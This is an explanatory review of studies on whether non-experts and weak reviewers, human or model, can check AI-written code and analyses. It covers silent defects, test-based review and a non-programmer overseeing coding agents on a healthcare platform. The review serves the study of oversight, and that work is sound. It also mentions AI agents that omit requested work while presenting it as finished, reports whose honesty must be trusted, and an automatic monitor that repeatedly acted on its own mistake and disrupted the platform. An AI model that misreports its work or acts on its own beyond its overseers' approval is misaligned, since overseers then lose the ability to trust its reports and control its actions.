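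They still looked for flaws in the technical material. Of the flaws they named, 72% involved technical content and 33% involved marketing (a flaw could count as both). The higher technical share may only mean that explanations of statistical methods contain more technical flaws to find.

The task of choosing a sales model shows why checking was difficult. The AI compared two models and picked the one with the lower mean squared error, about 134 million. This figure is the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual sales. Its square root, about 11,600, is a rough guide to the typical error, in the same units as sales. An error of that size could be excellent or terrible depending on how much the company sells, but the explanation gave no sales figure for comparison. One marketing associate saw no obvious deficiencies in the method. A chief marketing officer gave a better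 response, which required no statistics, by objecting that "we're just supposed to trust the results."

### Clearer steps and alternative methods

Virk and Liu suspected that participants overlooked the AI's decisions because they were buried in paragraphs, or accepted them because no alternative came to mind. In a second survey, 18 new participants read explanations divided into clear steps. For half of the tasks, each step also came with two alternatives, such as a different measure of error.

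Clear steps seemed to help people notice the simplest flaw, which was testing only one price. Five of the ten people in the first survey noticed it, compared with eight of the nine who saw the steps. Only four of nine noticed it when alternatives were added. The alternatives were mostly technical, and two participants said they focused too much on methods.

These differences could easily be due to chance. If the format made no difference, a gap as large as either one would arise about one time in seven (Fisher's exact test). The second survey also used newly generated analyses, so the format was not the only thing that changed. On four other tasks, the people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, although the alternatives did not point to those flaws. Virk and Liu treat this as early evidence that alternatives make people think harder.

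Their method also limits what the results say about checking code:

- **The code was hidden.** Participants could not run it or try a different price, so the surveys tested how well people judge a description of a program.
- **No analysis was free of flaws.** The surveys therefore give no over-rejection rate, and someone who distrusted every analysis without finding the fault would have counted as a failure.
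- **The researchers decided what counted as a flaw.** One participant wanted more data for testing than for training, which they classed as a misunderstanding. But they also give a test set that is too small as an example of a genuine flaw. If the data had one row per week, the AI's test set held only five or six rows, so the participant's worry was partly justified.
- **No data scientists took part.** A professional might also have missed many of these flaws in a paid online survey.

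### Knowing a fact and applying it

Most people who sell televisions presumably know that holidays affect sales. Virk and Liu think their participants had trouble applying such knowledge, or ordinary critical thinking, in an unfamiliar technical context. An explanation that discusses correlations and regression leads readers to ask whether the correlations are right. Asking what happened in the shops that week would expose the flaw, but nothing in the text prompts readers to do so.

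This explanation is plausible but untested. It could be tested by asking one group of marketers why TV sales jump on certain dates and showing another group the AI's analysis. If nearly everyone in the first group mentioned holidays and few in the second did, the analysis itself would be keeping people from using what they know. Boredom is another possible explanation, since some responses suggested little interest in the methods and a preference for visual summaries with recommendations.

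People also miss errors in their own field when no code is involved. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. On the measure used for programs, an expert's acceptance would multiply the odds that a rating is correct by about 1.6 (0.90 / 0.56). The experts also rarely acted on their doubts, revising 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. Part of the difficulty of checking AI-generated code may therefore be a more general difficulty with checking AI systems' work.

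If the technical setting is the problem, it might help to ask for the marketer's knowledge before showing the analysis. The tool could have the marketer list everything that affects TV sales, then show which items the program leaves out. The marketer would no longer have to find the omission in a description of regression, but would still have to know which omissions matter. Nobody in these surveys tried this.

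### When people can work out the right output

With output selection, students who knew no SQL could judge everyday database questions because the tables were small enough to work through. Some specialist tasks are also small enough to work through. The Glasgow Coma Scale, which doctors use to describe how conscious a patient is, adds scores of up to 4 for eye opening, 5 for speech and 6 for movement. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes a Python program that counted one of the values twice.

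Suppose a patient scores 3 for eye opening, 4 for speech and 5 for movement on the Glasgow Coma Scale, for a total of 12. A program that counts movement twice returns 17, which a doctor knows is impossible because the maximum is 15. For a patient who scores 2, 2 and 3, the same program returns 10 instead of 7. A total of 10 is plausible, but it moves the patient from the severe range to the moderate one. A nurse can catch the error by adding the three scores, without reading any Python. A programmer unfamiliar with the scale could catch it too, if someone told them that the total is the sum of the three scores.

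In the same benchmark, another program applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low. Even if the arithmetic was right, only someone who knows when doctors use the correction would notice the mistake.

*How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), the study by Gu and colleagues that O'Brien cites, used questions about familiar things such as hotels, flights and skin cream. The 22 participants worked at a large software company, and 13 were at most "somewhat comfortable" with programming. They saw the original data and the tables produced at each step, as well as the AI's code and explanation.

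When asked for the five top-rated Nivea products, the AI left out products listed under the brand "Nivea Men", which one participant confirmed by filtering the table. When asked which hotels had fallen in a ranking since 2021, the AI misread a column labeled "2021". A program manager who had never written code traced that error by looking at the tables. Most participants started with the AI's procedure, but they often checked possible issues against the data.

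Conditions were favorable because the researchers explained the goal of each analysis and removed columns from the most complicated tables. But the contrast with the sales analyses probably matters, because someone can look for Nivea Men in a table, while a marketer has nothing to look up after reading that a model has an error of 134 million.

AI judges may need the underlying data as well. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models looked for errors planted in the work of AI agents that use patients' electronic records. The judges needed to see the data the record system had returned to find errors that weren't visible in the agent's final answer. Seeing the agent's reasoning helped little, and models specialized in medicine were not necessarily better judges. Because the judges were models, the result only suggests that people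 would also gain more from the returned data than from the agent's reasoning.

### When nobody can see the right output

For some programs, nobody knows the correct output in advance, including the person who asked for the program. A hospital, for example, might run an analysis to find out how much a drug helped. The checker has no known answer to compare the output with, so they have to judge the method.

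*Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Codex 5.2 made consistent errors when it implemented inverse probability weighting methods. These methods correct for the fact that doctors do not assign treatments at random.

Suppose a drug has no effect, so 40% of severely ill patients and 80% of mildly ill patients recover with or without it. Doctors give it to 80 of 100 severely ill patients and 20 of 100 mildly ill ones. Then 48% of treated patients recover (32 + 16), compared with 72% of untreated patients (8 + 64). The drug looks harmful only because the patients who took it were sicker.

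Weighting fixes this by counting each patient 1/p times, where p is the patient's chance of getting the treatment they actually got. A severely ill patient who took the drug had an 80% chance of getting it, so they count 1.25 times. A mildly ill patient who took it had a 20% chance, so they count five times. With these weights, the recovery rate is 60% in both groups, and the false effect disappears.

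Now suppose the script makes one mistake. It uses untreated patients' chance of getting the drug instead of their chance of going without it. Their recovery rate comes out at 78%, so the drug looks harmful again. The script runs without an error message, and a comparison of 60% with 78% looks like any other medical result.

A doctor may know that the sickest patients get the drug first and still be unable to tell from the result that the weight is wrong. A programmer who knows no statistics would see nothing wrong with the formula. Running the code on the invented patients would expose the error, because we know in advance that the drug in the example does nothing. But thinking of such a test takes much of the statistical knowledge needed to write the formula correctly. So for this kind of task, checking seems to take about the same knowledge as writing, unless an expert has already built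 the test.

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* warns that clinical analyses can look plausible while containing errors that a nonexpert reviewer cannot see. In a kidney-transplant study, *Recipient Minus Donor Body Mass Index Difference and One-Year Graft Function*, the researchers had ChatGPT generate Python code for their statistics, then relied on their own review and editing. They acknowledge that coding errors may remain.

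### Overseers who can program

The scientists in O'Brien's study had at least some of both kinds of knowledge. Besides looking at outputs, five of the 14 she interviewed read generated code line by line. When a model had translated or reorganized existing code, four compared the outputs of the old and new versions. This is a good check because the old program supplies the expected outputs.

O'Brien found three cases in which a scientist had missed a problem:

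- **Signal processing.** A psychology student asked ChatGPT to turn the methods section of a paper into code. The result, about 40 lines long, smoothed the data over twice the intended window. It also had a step labeled as merging events that were close together, but the step had no effect. The student noticed neither fault until the interviewer asked.
- **An attention check.** A research assistant gave ChatGPT a script of more than 1,000 lines and asked which of two blocks of code to use. ChatGPT chose one for its style and error handling. But the blocks did different things. One told participants to turn up the volume and try again, while the other let them try up to twice more without mentioning volume.
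- **A camera.** A life scientist asked ChatGPT to add a feature to about 250 lines of code that controlled a camera. The new version no longer switched the camera on, and the scientist found out the next day, when there was no data from the night.

All three involved long blocks of code and requests that the scientists had not broken into smaller steps. The missing camera data was easy to notice because the folder was empty. The wrong smoothing window was harder to notice because a window twice the correct length still produces a smooth curve. The student had the paper with the correct length and could have compared the numbers, so having access to the fact was not enough there either.

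These cases don't show how often scientists miss errors. For a rough idea, O'Brien cites a study by Kabir and colleagues in which people with moderate programming experience reviewed ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. They failed to identify the incorrect parts in 39% of the answers.

People well trained in both the field and its software also make and miss mistakes. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) cites a large project that re-ran published studies in economics and political science and found coding errors in 25% of the papers, not counting minor problems such as wrong file paths. An overseer who insisted on fewer errors than this would hold the AI to a higher standard than many published researchers meet.

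*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps such people. The study randomly assigned 288 social scientists to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours to reproduce a published result and look for coding errors. Typical errors were joining two datasets incorrectly or leaving out people the article said were included. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT lead with little supervision.

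Teams without AI reproduced the results 94% of the time and teams with an AI assistant 91% of the time, but the unassisted teams found significantly more major coding errors. Teams led by ChatGPT reproduced only 37% of the results and found fewer errors of every kind. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) adds that AI-led teams did especially badly with code that mishandled the data because it was conceptually wrong.

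The teams used ChatGPT in 2024, and Brodeur and colleagues regard the result for AI-led teams as a lower limit on what AI can do. Current models would probably do much better. The more lasting lesson may be that an assistant can cause skilled people to miss errors they would have found alone. This affects non-experts less because they would have found fewer errors on their own.

### Checking rules for a robot

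Formal specifications are supposed to make checking easier, because a person can review a few exact rules without reading the program. Researchers often describe these specifications as easy for people to interpret. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed 25 papers that made this claim and found that none had tested it on people.

In one test, 62 participants, mostly from the general public, saw a simple game of capture the flag on a grid and a set of rules for the blue team's robots. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true throughout a period or at some point within it.

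For example, a rule might require a robot to reach its target within 30 steps. The rule is sensible, but it allows a route where an opponent catches the robot. To notice that a rule about opponents is missing, the person checking has to think of a bad route that the existing rules permit.

Participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so calling them all valid without reading any would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to call specifications valid, so they were usually right about the valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it.

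Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 participants who knew the subject were highly confident both when they were right and when they were wrong. Translating the rules into English made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English version.

People therefore struggled mainly to consider everything the rules of the game allowed. The notation was not the main obstacle, and neither was domain knowledge, since everyone had learned the rules. This suggests that a plain-English explanation from an AI system may not be enough to make a program safe to judge.

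In a follow-up, *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) asked 55 people to judge whether longer specifications for a similar game were valid. Some had to draw three winning routes before calling a specification valid, or one losing route before calling it invalid. This roughly doubled their time, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. They were right 66% or 67% of the time, not significantly more often than people who drew nothing, who were right 62% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%. The researchers had excluded eight people who gave up. Familiarity with formal methods made no significant difference either.

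One participant imagined that the robot was trying to get caught and checked whether the rules would stop it, which is a good way to look for a missing rule. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people who do similar work for a living, such as lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants. They also suggest having software find unusual cases and show them to the person. The task would then be more like the crowd workers' task of judging single sequences of lights, which is much easier than judging every sequence a formula allows.

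In a report on a research seminar, Chechik, Kang and colleagues also say that little is known about how to confirm that a specification matches what its user wants.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested the same people on both writing and checking programs while varying their knowledge of the field. Virk and Liu measured only checking, and their participants all worked in business. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Data Analysis* describes a randomized trial at a public health institute that compared scores by programming level, but the participants produced analyses with or without ChatGPT. Siu and colleagues varied participants' expertise in the notation, but the game was new to everyone.

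A better experiment would recruit four groups: accountants who can program, accountants who can't, programmers who know no accounting, and people who know neither. Each person would try to write some payroll scripts and judge others, half of which would be correct. Only some of the scripts would have outputs that a person could work out by hand. The experimenters would calculate each group's catch rate and over-rejection rate from its judgments, then compare these with how well the group wrote scripts to measure its checking advantage.

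The groups would need to be much larger than those in the marketing surveys. If each person judged one faulty script, an experiment would need about 90 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 50% and 70%. Having each person judge several scripts would reduce that number.

The most useful comparison for non-experts would be between accountants who can program and accountants who can't. If those who can't program caught as many wrong payroll rules as those who can, an employer could rely on them to check the rules and ask an engineer to look only for software faults, such as payslips left in a shared folder. If they caught far fewer, the employer would need someone who understands both payroll and code, even to find faults that have nothing to do with programming.

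## Can a non-programmer oversee agents that build whole systems?

Most of the programs in the studies so far were short, such as a query, a pattern or a single function. A coding agent can change many files for one request, run its own tests and report that the work is finished. Someone who can pick the right output for a table of three students may be less able to check a booking system with a database, user accounts and nightly backups.

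A larger program gives the overseer more to check, and agents add to this. Wang and colleagues found that agents' patches for a standard set of software problems were consistently longer than the reference solutions. They also cite a survey in which less experienced developers reported both the biggest gains in productivity and the most trouble reviewing what agents produce.

There is little direct evidence on whether non-programmers can oversee agents that build whole systems. Most of the related evidence comes from people who can program or from AI models acting as reviewers, but one case study follows a non-programmer who runs a healthcare platform.

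### Silent defects and visible failures

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. Everyone knew at least basic Python. Six were beginners who could read and write simple scripts, 23 were intermediate and seven were advanced. Each task was to produce one function that a gym might need, such as one that adds up what each member owes.

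The researchers controlled what the agent produced. Each participant received correct code in two tasks, code with a silent defect in two, and code that visibly failed in two. Automatic checks caught the visible failures but not the silent defects. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, and ask the agent questions.

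They readily noticed the visible failures. This was almost guaranteed, because nobody could move on until the checks passed, and a comment next to the failed check explained the problem. With silent defects, participants found and fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. The rate varied widely from task to task:

| Task | Silent defect | A case that exposes it | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merges classes that are back to back | One class ends at 10:00 and the next starts at 10:00 | 1 of 12 |
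| List who attended each class | Drops a member from every class after the first | One member attends two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Show each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading listed instead of the latest | A machine's newer reading comes second in the list | 4 of 12 |
| Put the waiting list in order | Keeps the first request listed instead of the earliest | A member's earlier request comes later in the list | 5 of 11 |
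| Remove duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | The list contains both spellings | 6 of 12 |
| Add up each member's charges | Ignores refunds | A member has a charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |

People don't need to know Python to judge these cases. A member who paid $50 and got $50 back owes nothing, and anyone who has booked a class knows that two classes in a row are separate classes. The hard part is thinking of the cases, as it was with the two students called Alice.

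Even so, people with more programming experience did better. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The beginners' figure represents about two tasks out of 12, so it is very rough. The correlation between experience and success was moderate (0.34) and statistically significant. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference.

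If this trend holds, someone who doesn't know Python would probably catch almost nothing by reading the code. But a gym manager might think of the refund or the back-to-back classes sooner than a programmer would. The study had no such participants, so it didn't test this.

Faults also accumulate in a larger system. If a system had five silent defects and an overseer had an independent 39% chance of fixing each one, the overseer would fix all five less than 1% of the time.

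### Confidence and warnings

Participants had little idea when they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed it. Asking an expert only about the doubtful cases might have worked in the debates that Carro and colleagues studied, but it would have failed here because the participants had few doubts.

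Time was a better sign of whether people had fixed the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though part of the difference must be the time it took to repair it.

Dissanayake and colleagues also traced where the checking broke down across the 71 tasks:

- In 6 tasks, the participant relied on the supplied checks alone.
- In 23, the participant did only general checking, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" the code.
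- In 40, the participant looked into a specific risk, and in 35 of these they obtained evidence that exposed the defect.
- In 30 of those 35, the participant recognized what the evidence meant, and in 26 they fixed the defect.

In the remaining two tasks, participants fixed the defect without this kind of targeted testing.

So participants usually recognized revealing evidence when they saw it, but in about half of the tasks they never obtained any. This fits the earlier finding that people judge a case more easily than they think of one. The comparison slightly overstates how easily people judge, because someone who decides to test a refund already has an idea of what should happen.

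A tool that proposed revealing cases would therefore address the largest loss. One participant instead had the agent write tests and then ran them. This is less promising because it helps only if the person can tell what the tests leave out.

People improved with feedback. After the first three tasks, they saw which of their solutions were wrong, and their success with silent defects rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted in the second half, though no more frequent. One participant said that failing a task they had felt sure of suggested "there might be a trap in the questions." Users of a real system rarely get this feedback, since a silent defect may go unnoticed for months.

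A visible failure may also make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. When a silent defect came right after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second group, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds, overseers will be least alert with the most reliable agents, because those agents seldom fail visibly.

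The paper does not report how often participants changed code that was already correct. The tasks were also single functions with planted faults, which is far from a whole system.

### Understanding code that an agent wrote

People who build a system with an agent might learn how it works as they go, and so become better at overseeing it. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested this with 54 computer science students. Each student built a browser game, a variation on tic-tac-toe with a 5-by-5 board and two symbols per turn. Half had an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic pieces of code, so they had to write most of the code themselves.

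The agent's users finished faster, and their games met more of the requirements. Everyone then answered questions about their own code, seeing only the short pieces quoted in the questions. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

| Question | Used the agent | Used the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names and elements are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
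| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen to the website if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50% on the second question, so the agent's users barely recognized their own code. An overseer can manage without recognizing code, but it is a more serious problem if they don't know what a piece of it is for.

The last question is probably closest to an overseer's job, and the groups did equally well on it. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who use agents still understand how their website behaves without understanding the code. The second explanation, if right, is fairly good news for non-programmers, who have to rely on behavior anyway.

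The students also had to extend their games without the agent, for example by adding a reset button. Students who had used the agent started from better code but did not do significantly better. In the researchers' statistical model, their weaker understanding hurt them about as much as the better starting code helped.

When they had the agent, students with weak web skills produced games about as accurate as those of stronger students, but their understanding was still worse. A manager therefore can't tell from a working website whether the person who built it could check the next change.

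These students had a fair sense of their own limits, unlike the participants who missed silent defects, and those who rated their understanding higher tended to score higher on the questions. People may be better at judging how well they understand their code than whether it is correct. Most of the agent's users wanted to keep using it, even though they reported weaker understanding.

How students reviewed the agent's edits may have affected their scores on the questions. Seven students who approved edits file by file averaged 78%, while six who let edits go through automatically by sending another request averaged 62%. But the students who approved edits file by file also knew more about web programming at the start, and both groups were very small.

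None of the students had to find a fault, so the study measured understanding rather than oversight. All of them could also program. Someone who has never programmed starts without that understanding, and the results suggest they would gain little of it by directing an agent.

### Shortcuts that experienced developers use

Professionals don't read everything either. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents regularly, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers worked. Some read every line when the code mattered. But many relied on shortcuts:

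- They read the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They glanced over the code, the agent's reasoning or its summary of the changes.
- They trusted the agent when they were working with something unfamiliar.

A non-programmer can use all of these, at least in part, since plans and summaries are in English. But a developer applies the last one to an occasional unfamiliar library, while for a non-programmer all of the code is unfamiliar. After reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit," one developer shipped a working feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

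Another developer gave the same request to two agents and trusted the answer more when they agreed. Comparing answers would catch some random mistakes but miss those that both agents make.

Before the agent started, the developers also limited what could go wrong, for example by listing things it must never delete or by running it in an isolated environment. This requires somebody who knows which limits to set, as with the payroll script.

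Dhanorkar and colleagues did not measure how often the shortcuts fail. One developer argued that nobody would need to look at the code if a person had reviewed the test cases and they fully captured what the customer wanted. The overseer would then check the tests instead, and how well this could work depends on how good the tests are.

### A missing case in Django

Guo and colleagues studied what kind of evidence lets a weak reviewer judge an agent's work. Their main collection has 154 records of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, trying to fix reported problems in ten open-source Python projects. Each record contains the agent's steps, its patch and usually a summary. The projects' official tests, which the agent had not seen, showed that 101 submissions were defective. Of these, 76 left out something requested, 16 made no change to the code, and nine broke something that had worked.

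One of the omissions concerned Django, a widely used Python toolkit for building websites. Its database filter "isnull" finds records where a field is empty when a developer sets it to True, and records where the field is not empty when it is set to False. The request was to make the filter reject any other value.

The agent added a guard that refuses a value if it is "not in (True, False)", which reads almost exactly like the request. But Python decides whether a value is in a list by checking whether it equals one of the items, and it treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the guard also accepts 1.

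| Value | Does it equal True or False? | What the guard does | What it should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | Accepts it | Accept it |
| "yes" | No | Refuses it | Refuse it |
| 2 | No | Refuses it | Refuse it |
| 1 | Yes, it equals True | Accepts it | Refuse it |

The number 0 also gets through because it equals False. A correct guard would check the value's type, which distinguishes the number 1 from True.

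The patch looks convincing because it changes the right part of the code and includes a test the agent added. Someone who knows no Python could not find the fault by reading it, but they could tell it was wrong if they knew that only True and False were allowed and saw the new version accept a 1.

### What evidence a weak reviewer needs

The six reviewers were AI models, so this is only indirect evidence about people. They could not reliably find defects from the patch alone. In a trial set of 32 records, Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest of the models, accepted all nine patches that omitted something. GPT-4.1 caught 27% of the defects. In other collections, Llama-3.1-8B accepted 64 of 137 submissions that contained no changes.

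Even with the agent's full record, Qwen-2.5-32B caught only 17% of the omissions. In one test, agents' own reports revealed 19 of the 24 omissions that researchers had planted, but relying on such reports means trusting the agent to be honest.

Model reviewers did much better when told what was missing. Guo and colleagues took 15 correct patches and deleted one necessary branch from each. Llama-3.1-8B caught 7% of these omissions from an organized summary. When the summary also named the missing piece, Llama and the three other models in the test caught all of them. The models in effect had a perfect critic, because the researchers had made the deletions themselves and knew what was missing.

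For real patches, nobody had such a list. An organized summary with unchecked warnings led reviewers to reject more defective patches, but also more good ones. Guo and colleagues then gave the reviewers the results of the official tests. They used the trial set to choose how to present these results, then used the other 122 records, 90 defective and 32 acceptable.

| Reviewer | Catch rate, unchecked summary | Over-rejection rate, unchecked summary | Catch rate, official tests | Over-rejection rate, official tests |
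|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5 (32B) | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5 (72B) | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

With the official results, five of the six reviewers improved on both measures, and two made no mistakes. Larger models were not consistently better. (The number after each name gives its size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training.)

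The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because reviewers saw results from the same official tests that decided which patches counted as correct. A "failed" result more or less gave them the answer. Guo and colleagues call the result an upper bound and note that these tests would not be available in ordinary use.

It still shows that a weak reviewer can use a decisive result if someone supplies it. A person who can't program can read "the required tests failed" as well as anyone. Some of the models had trouble even with this. Llama-3.1-8B rejected a correct patch, claiming that the tests had failed while quoting a line showing that they had passed. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend that software apply a clear test result automatically, without having a small model interpret it.

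### Checks without the official tests

A company that asks an agent for new software has no official tests waiting. Guo and colleagues built an automatic procedure to see how far a reviewer could get without them:

1. Reject the patch if it changes nothing.
2. Reject it if an automatic analysis of the code finds an error that the patch caused.
3. Have a language model write a test for the requested behavior and run it on the old version. Discard the test if the old version passes, or if it fails for an unrelated reason such as a setup error.
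4. Run the remaining test on the new version. Accept the patch if it passes and reject it if it fails.
5. If no usable test exists, let Llama-3.1-8B decide, with the option of answering "uncertain."

Running the test on the old version confirms that the test checks for something that version lacked. For the Django request, a good test would pass the number 1 to the filter and expect the filter to refuse it. The old version accepts the 1, so the test fails there, as it should. The agent's version also accepts it, so the test fails again and the procedure rejects the patch.

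On 121 of the records, the procedure rejected 76% of the defective patches and 66% of the correct ones. It reached a decision on 108 of the records and got a third of those wrong. These figures imply that it accepted 19 patches, of which only four (21%) were correct, while 26% of all the patches were correct. A user could therefore learn nothing useful from its approval. Its rejections were barely more informative, since 76% of the rejected patches were defective, compared with 74% of all patches.

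The small model in the last step, which had to decide 85 of the cases, made 19 of the 21 wrong rejections. A stronger reviewer might do better on those cases but would still lack decisive evidence.

The generated tests were also more useful for rejecting patches than for accepting them. Patches that failed their test were defective 82% of the time, but patches that passed were correct only 30% of the time. In one case, the test covered only one of the required behaviors, and the patch lacked the others. A non-programmer should therefore not accept a patch just because it passes a single test.

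Newer agents probably leave fewer defects than these, so the same over-rejection rate would cost a user more good patches.

### A healthcare platform run by a non-programmer

Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, describe the case closest to this question, a real platform that coding agents wrote to support a healthcare practice with note-taking, scheduling and payroll. The person who runs it, whom they call the operator, has no formal software training and could not have built it alone. They interviewed her twice and compared her account, where they could, with six months of project records.

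She oversaw the agents through a series of checks rather than by reading all their code. She described a feature, and the agent proposed an approach, which she approved or sent back. After the agent wrote the code, automatic tests ran and a second agent reviewed the change without having seen the first agent's conversation. The change then went to staging, a private copy of the platform where she could try it out. Nothing reached the live platform without her approval, and the agents had no access to the live data.

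For difficult decisions, she could ask AI models from several companies the same question without showing any of them the others' answers. She also decided which lessons went into a file of project rules that the main agent read at the start of each session.

Staging worked well for anything she could see. She could open a page or go through a scheduling task and judge whether it behaved as she wanted. This is much like judging a query by its output, except that she chose the cases herself.

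Backups and security checks were different, because they run in the background and she could not see directly whether they worked. She relied on other software to tell her, and some of that software was misleading:

- **Backup monitors.** Several checked that steps in the backup process had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed.
- **An audit.** It stopped running, and nothing reported a failure.
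- **A pass rate.** One report counted only the checks that had returned a result. If five of 20 checks never ran and the other 15 passed, a report like this would show 100%.
- **An automatic repair.** A monitor mistook long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to fix it, which disrupted the platform.

These are examples of the oracle problem, made harder because each false signal either reassured her or led to action without her. The repair did the most damage because the monitor could act on its own mistake. If it had only sent her a message, the mistake would have wasted some of her time.

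She learned from such failures. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told Ferris and Bonilla. To test a check, she had the failure recreated and confirmed that the check detected it. This is similar to running a new test on the old version of the code. It takes little programming knowledge to understand, although an agent may have to set it up.

Someone in her position could do the same for backups by restoring one to a separate, secure computer and looking for last week's appointments. Reading the appointments is easy, but the operator would first have to know that a backup can finish without an error and still be unusable.

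Ferris and Bonilla also compared her checks with four outside lists: two rankings of common web security risks, a ranking of dangerous software weaknesses, and the relevant US rules on the security of health data. Nobody had consulted these lists when building the checks. The existing checks covered 69 of the 84 items that applied, or 82%.

That is a respectable result for someone without software training, but it doesn't show that the platform was secure. An attacker may need only one of the 15 remaining items. A check can also be designed to cover an item and still fail, as the backup monitors did. And because the lists are public, the AI models that helped her may have learned them in training, so the match is weak evidence of how she would do with an unfamiliar kind of risk.

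The agents that reviewed the code came from the same family of models as the agent that wrote it. Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge that the reviewing agents may share the writing agent's blind spots.

The study covers one platform and one operator, who may be unusually persistent. She also helped design the oversight that the study assesses, which could have made the account too favorable. Ferris and Bonilla tried to limit this by concentrating on specific failures. But they had no similar platform for comparison, and they don't claim that her methods reduced the number of defects or would be enough for anyone else. The records also contain only the failures somebody noticed, so they can't show how many faults remain in the platform.
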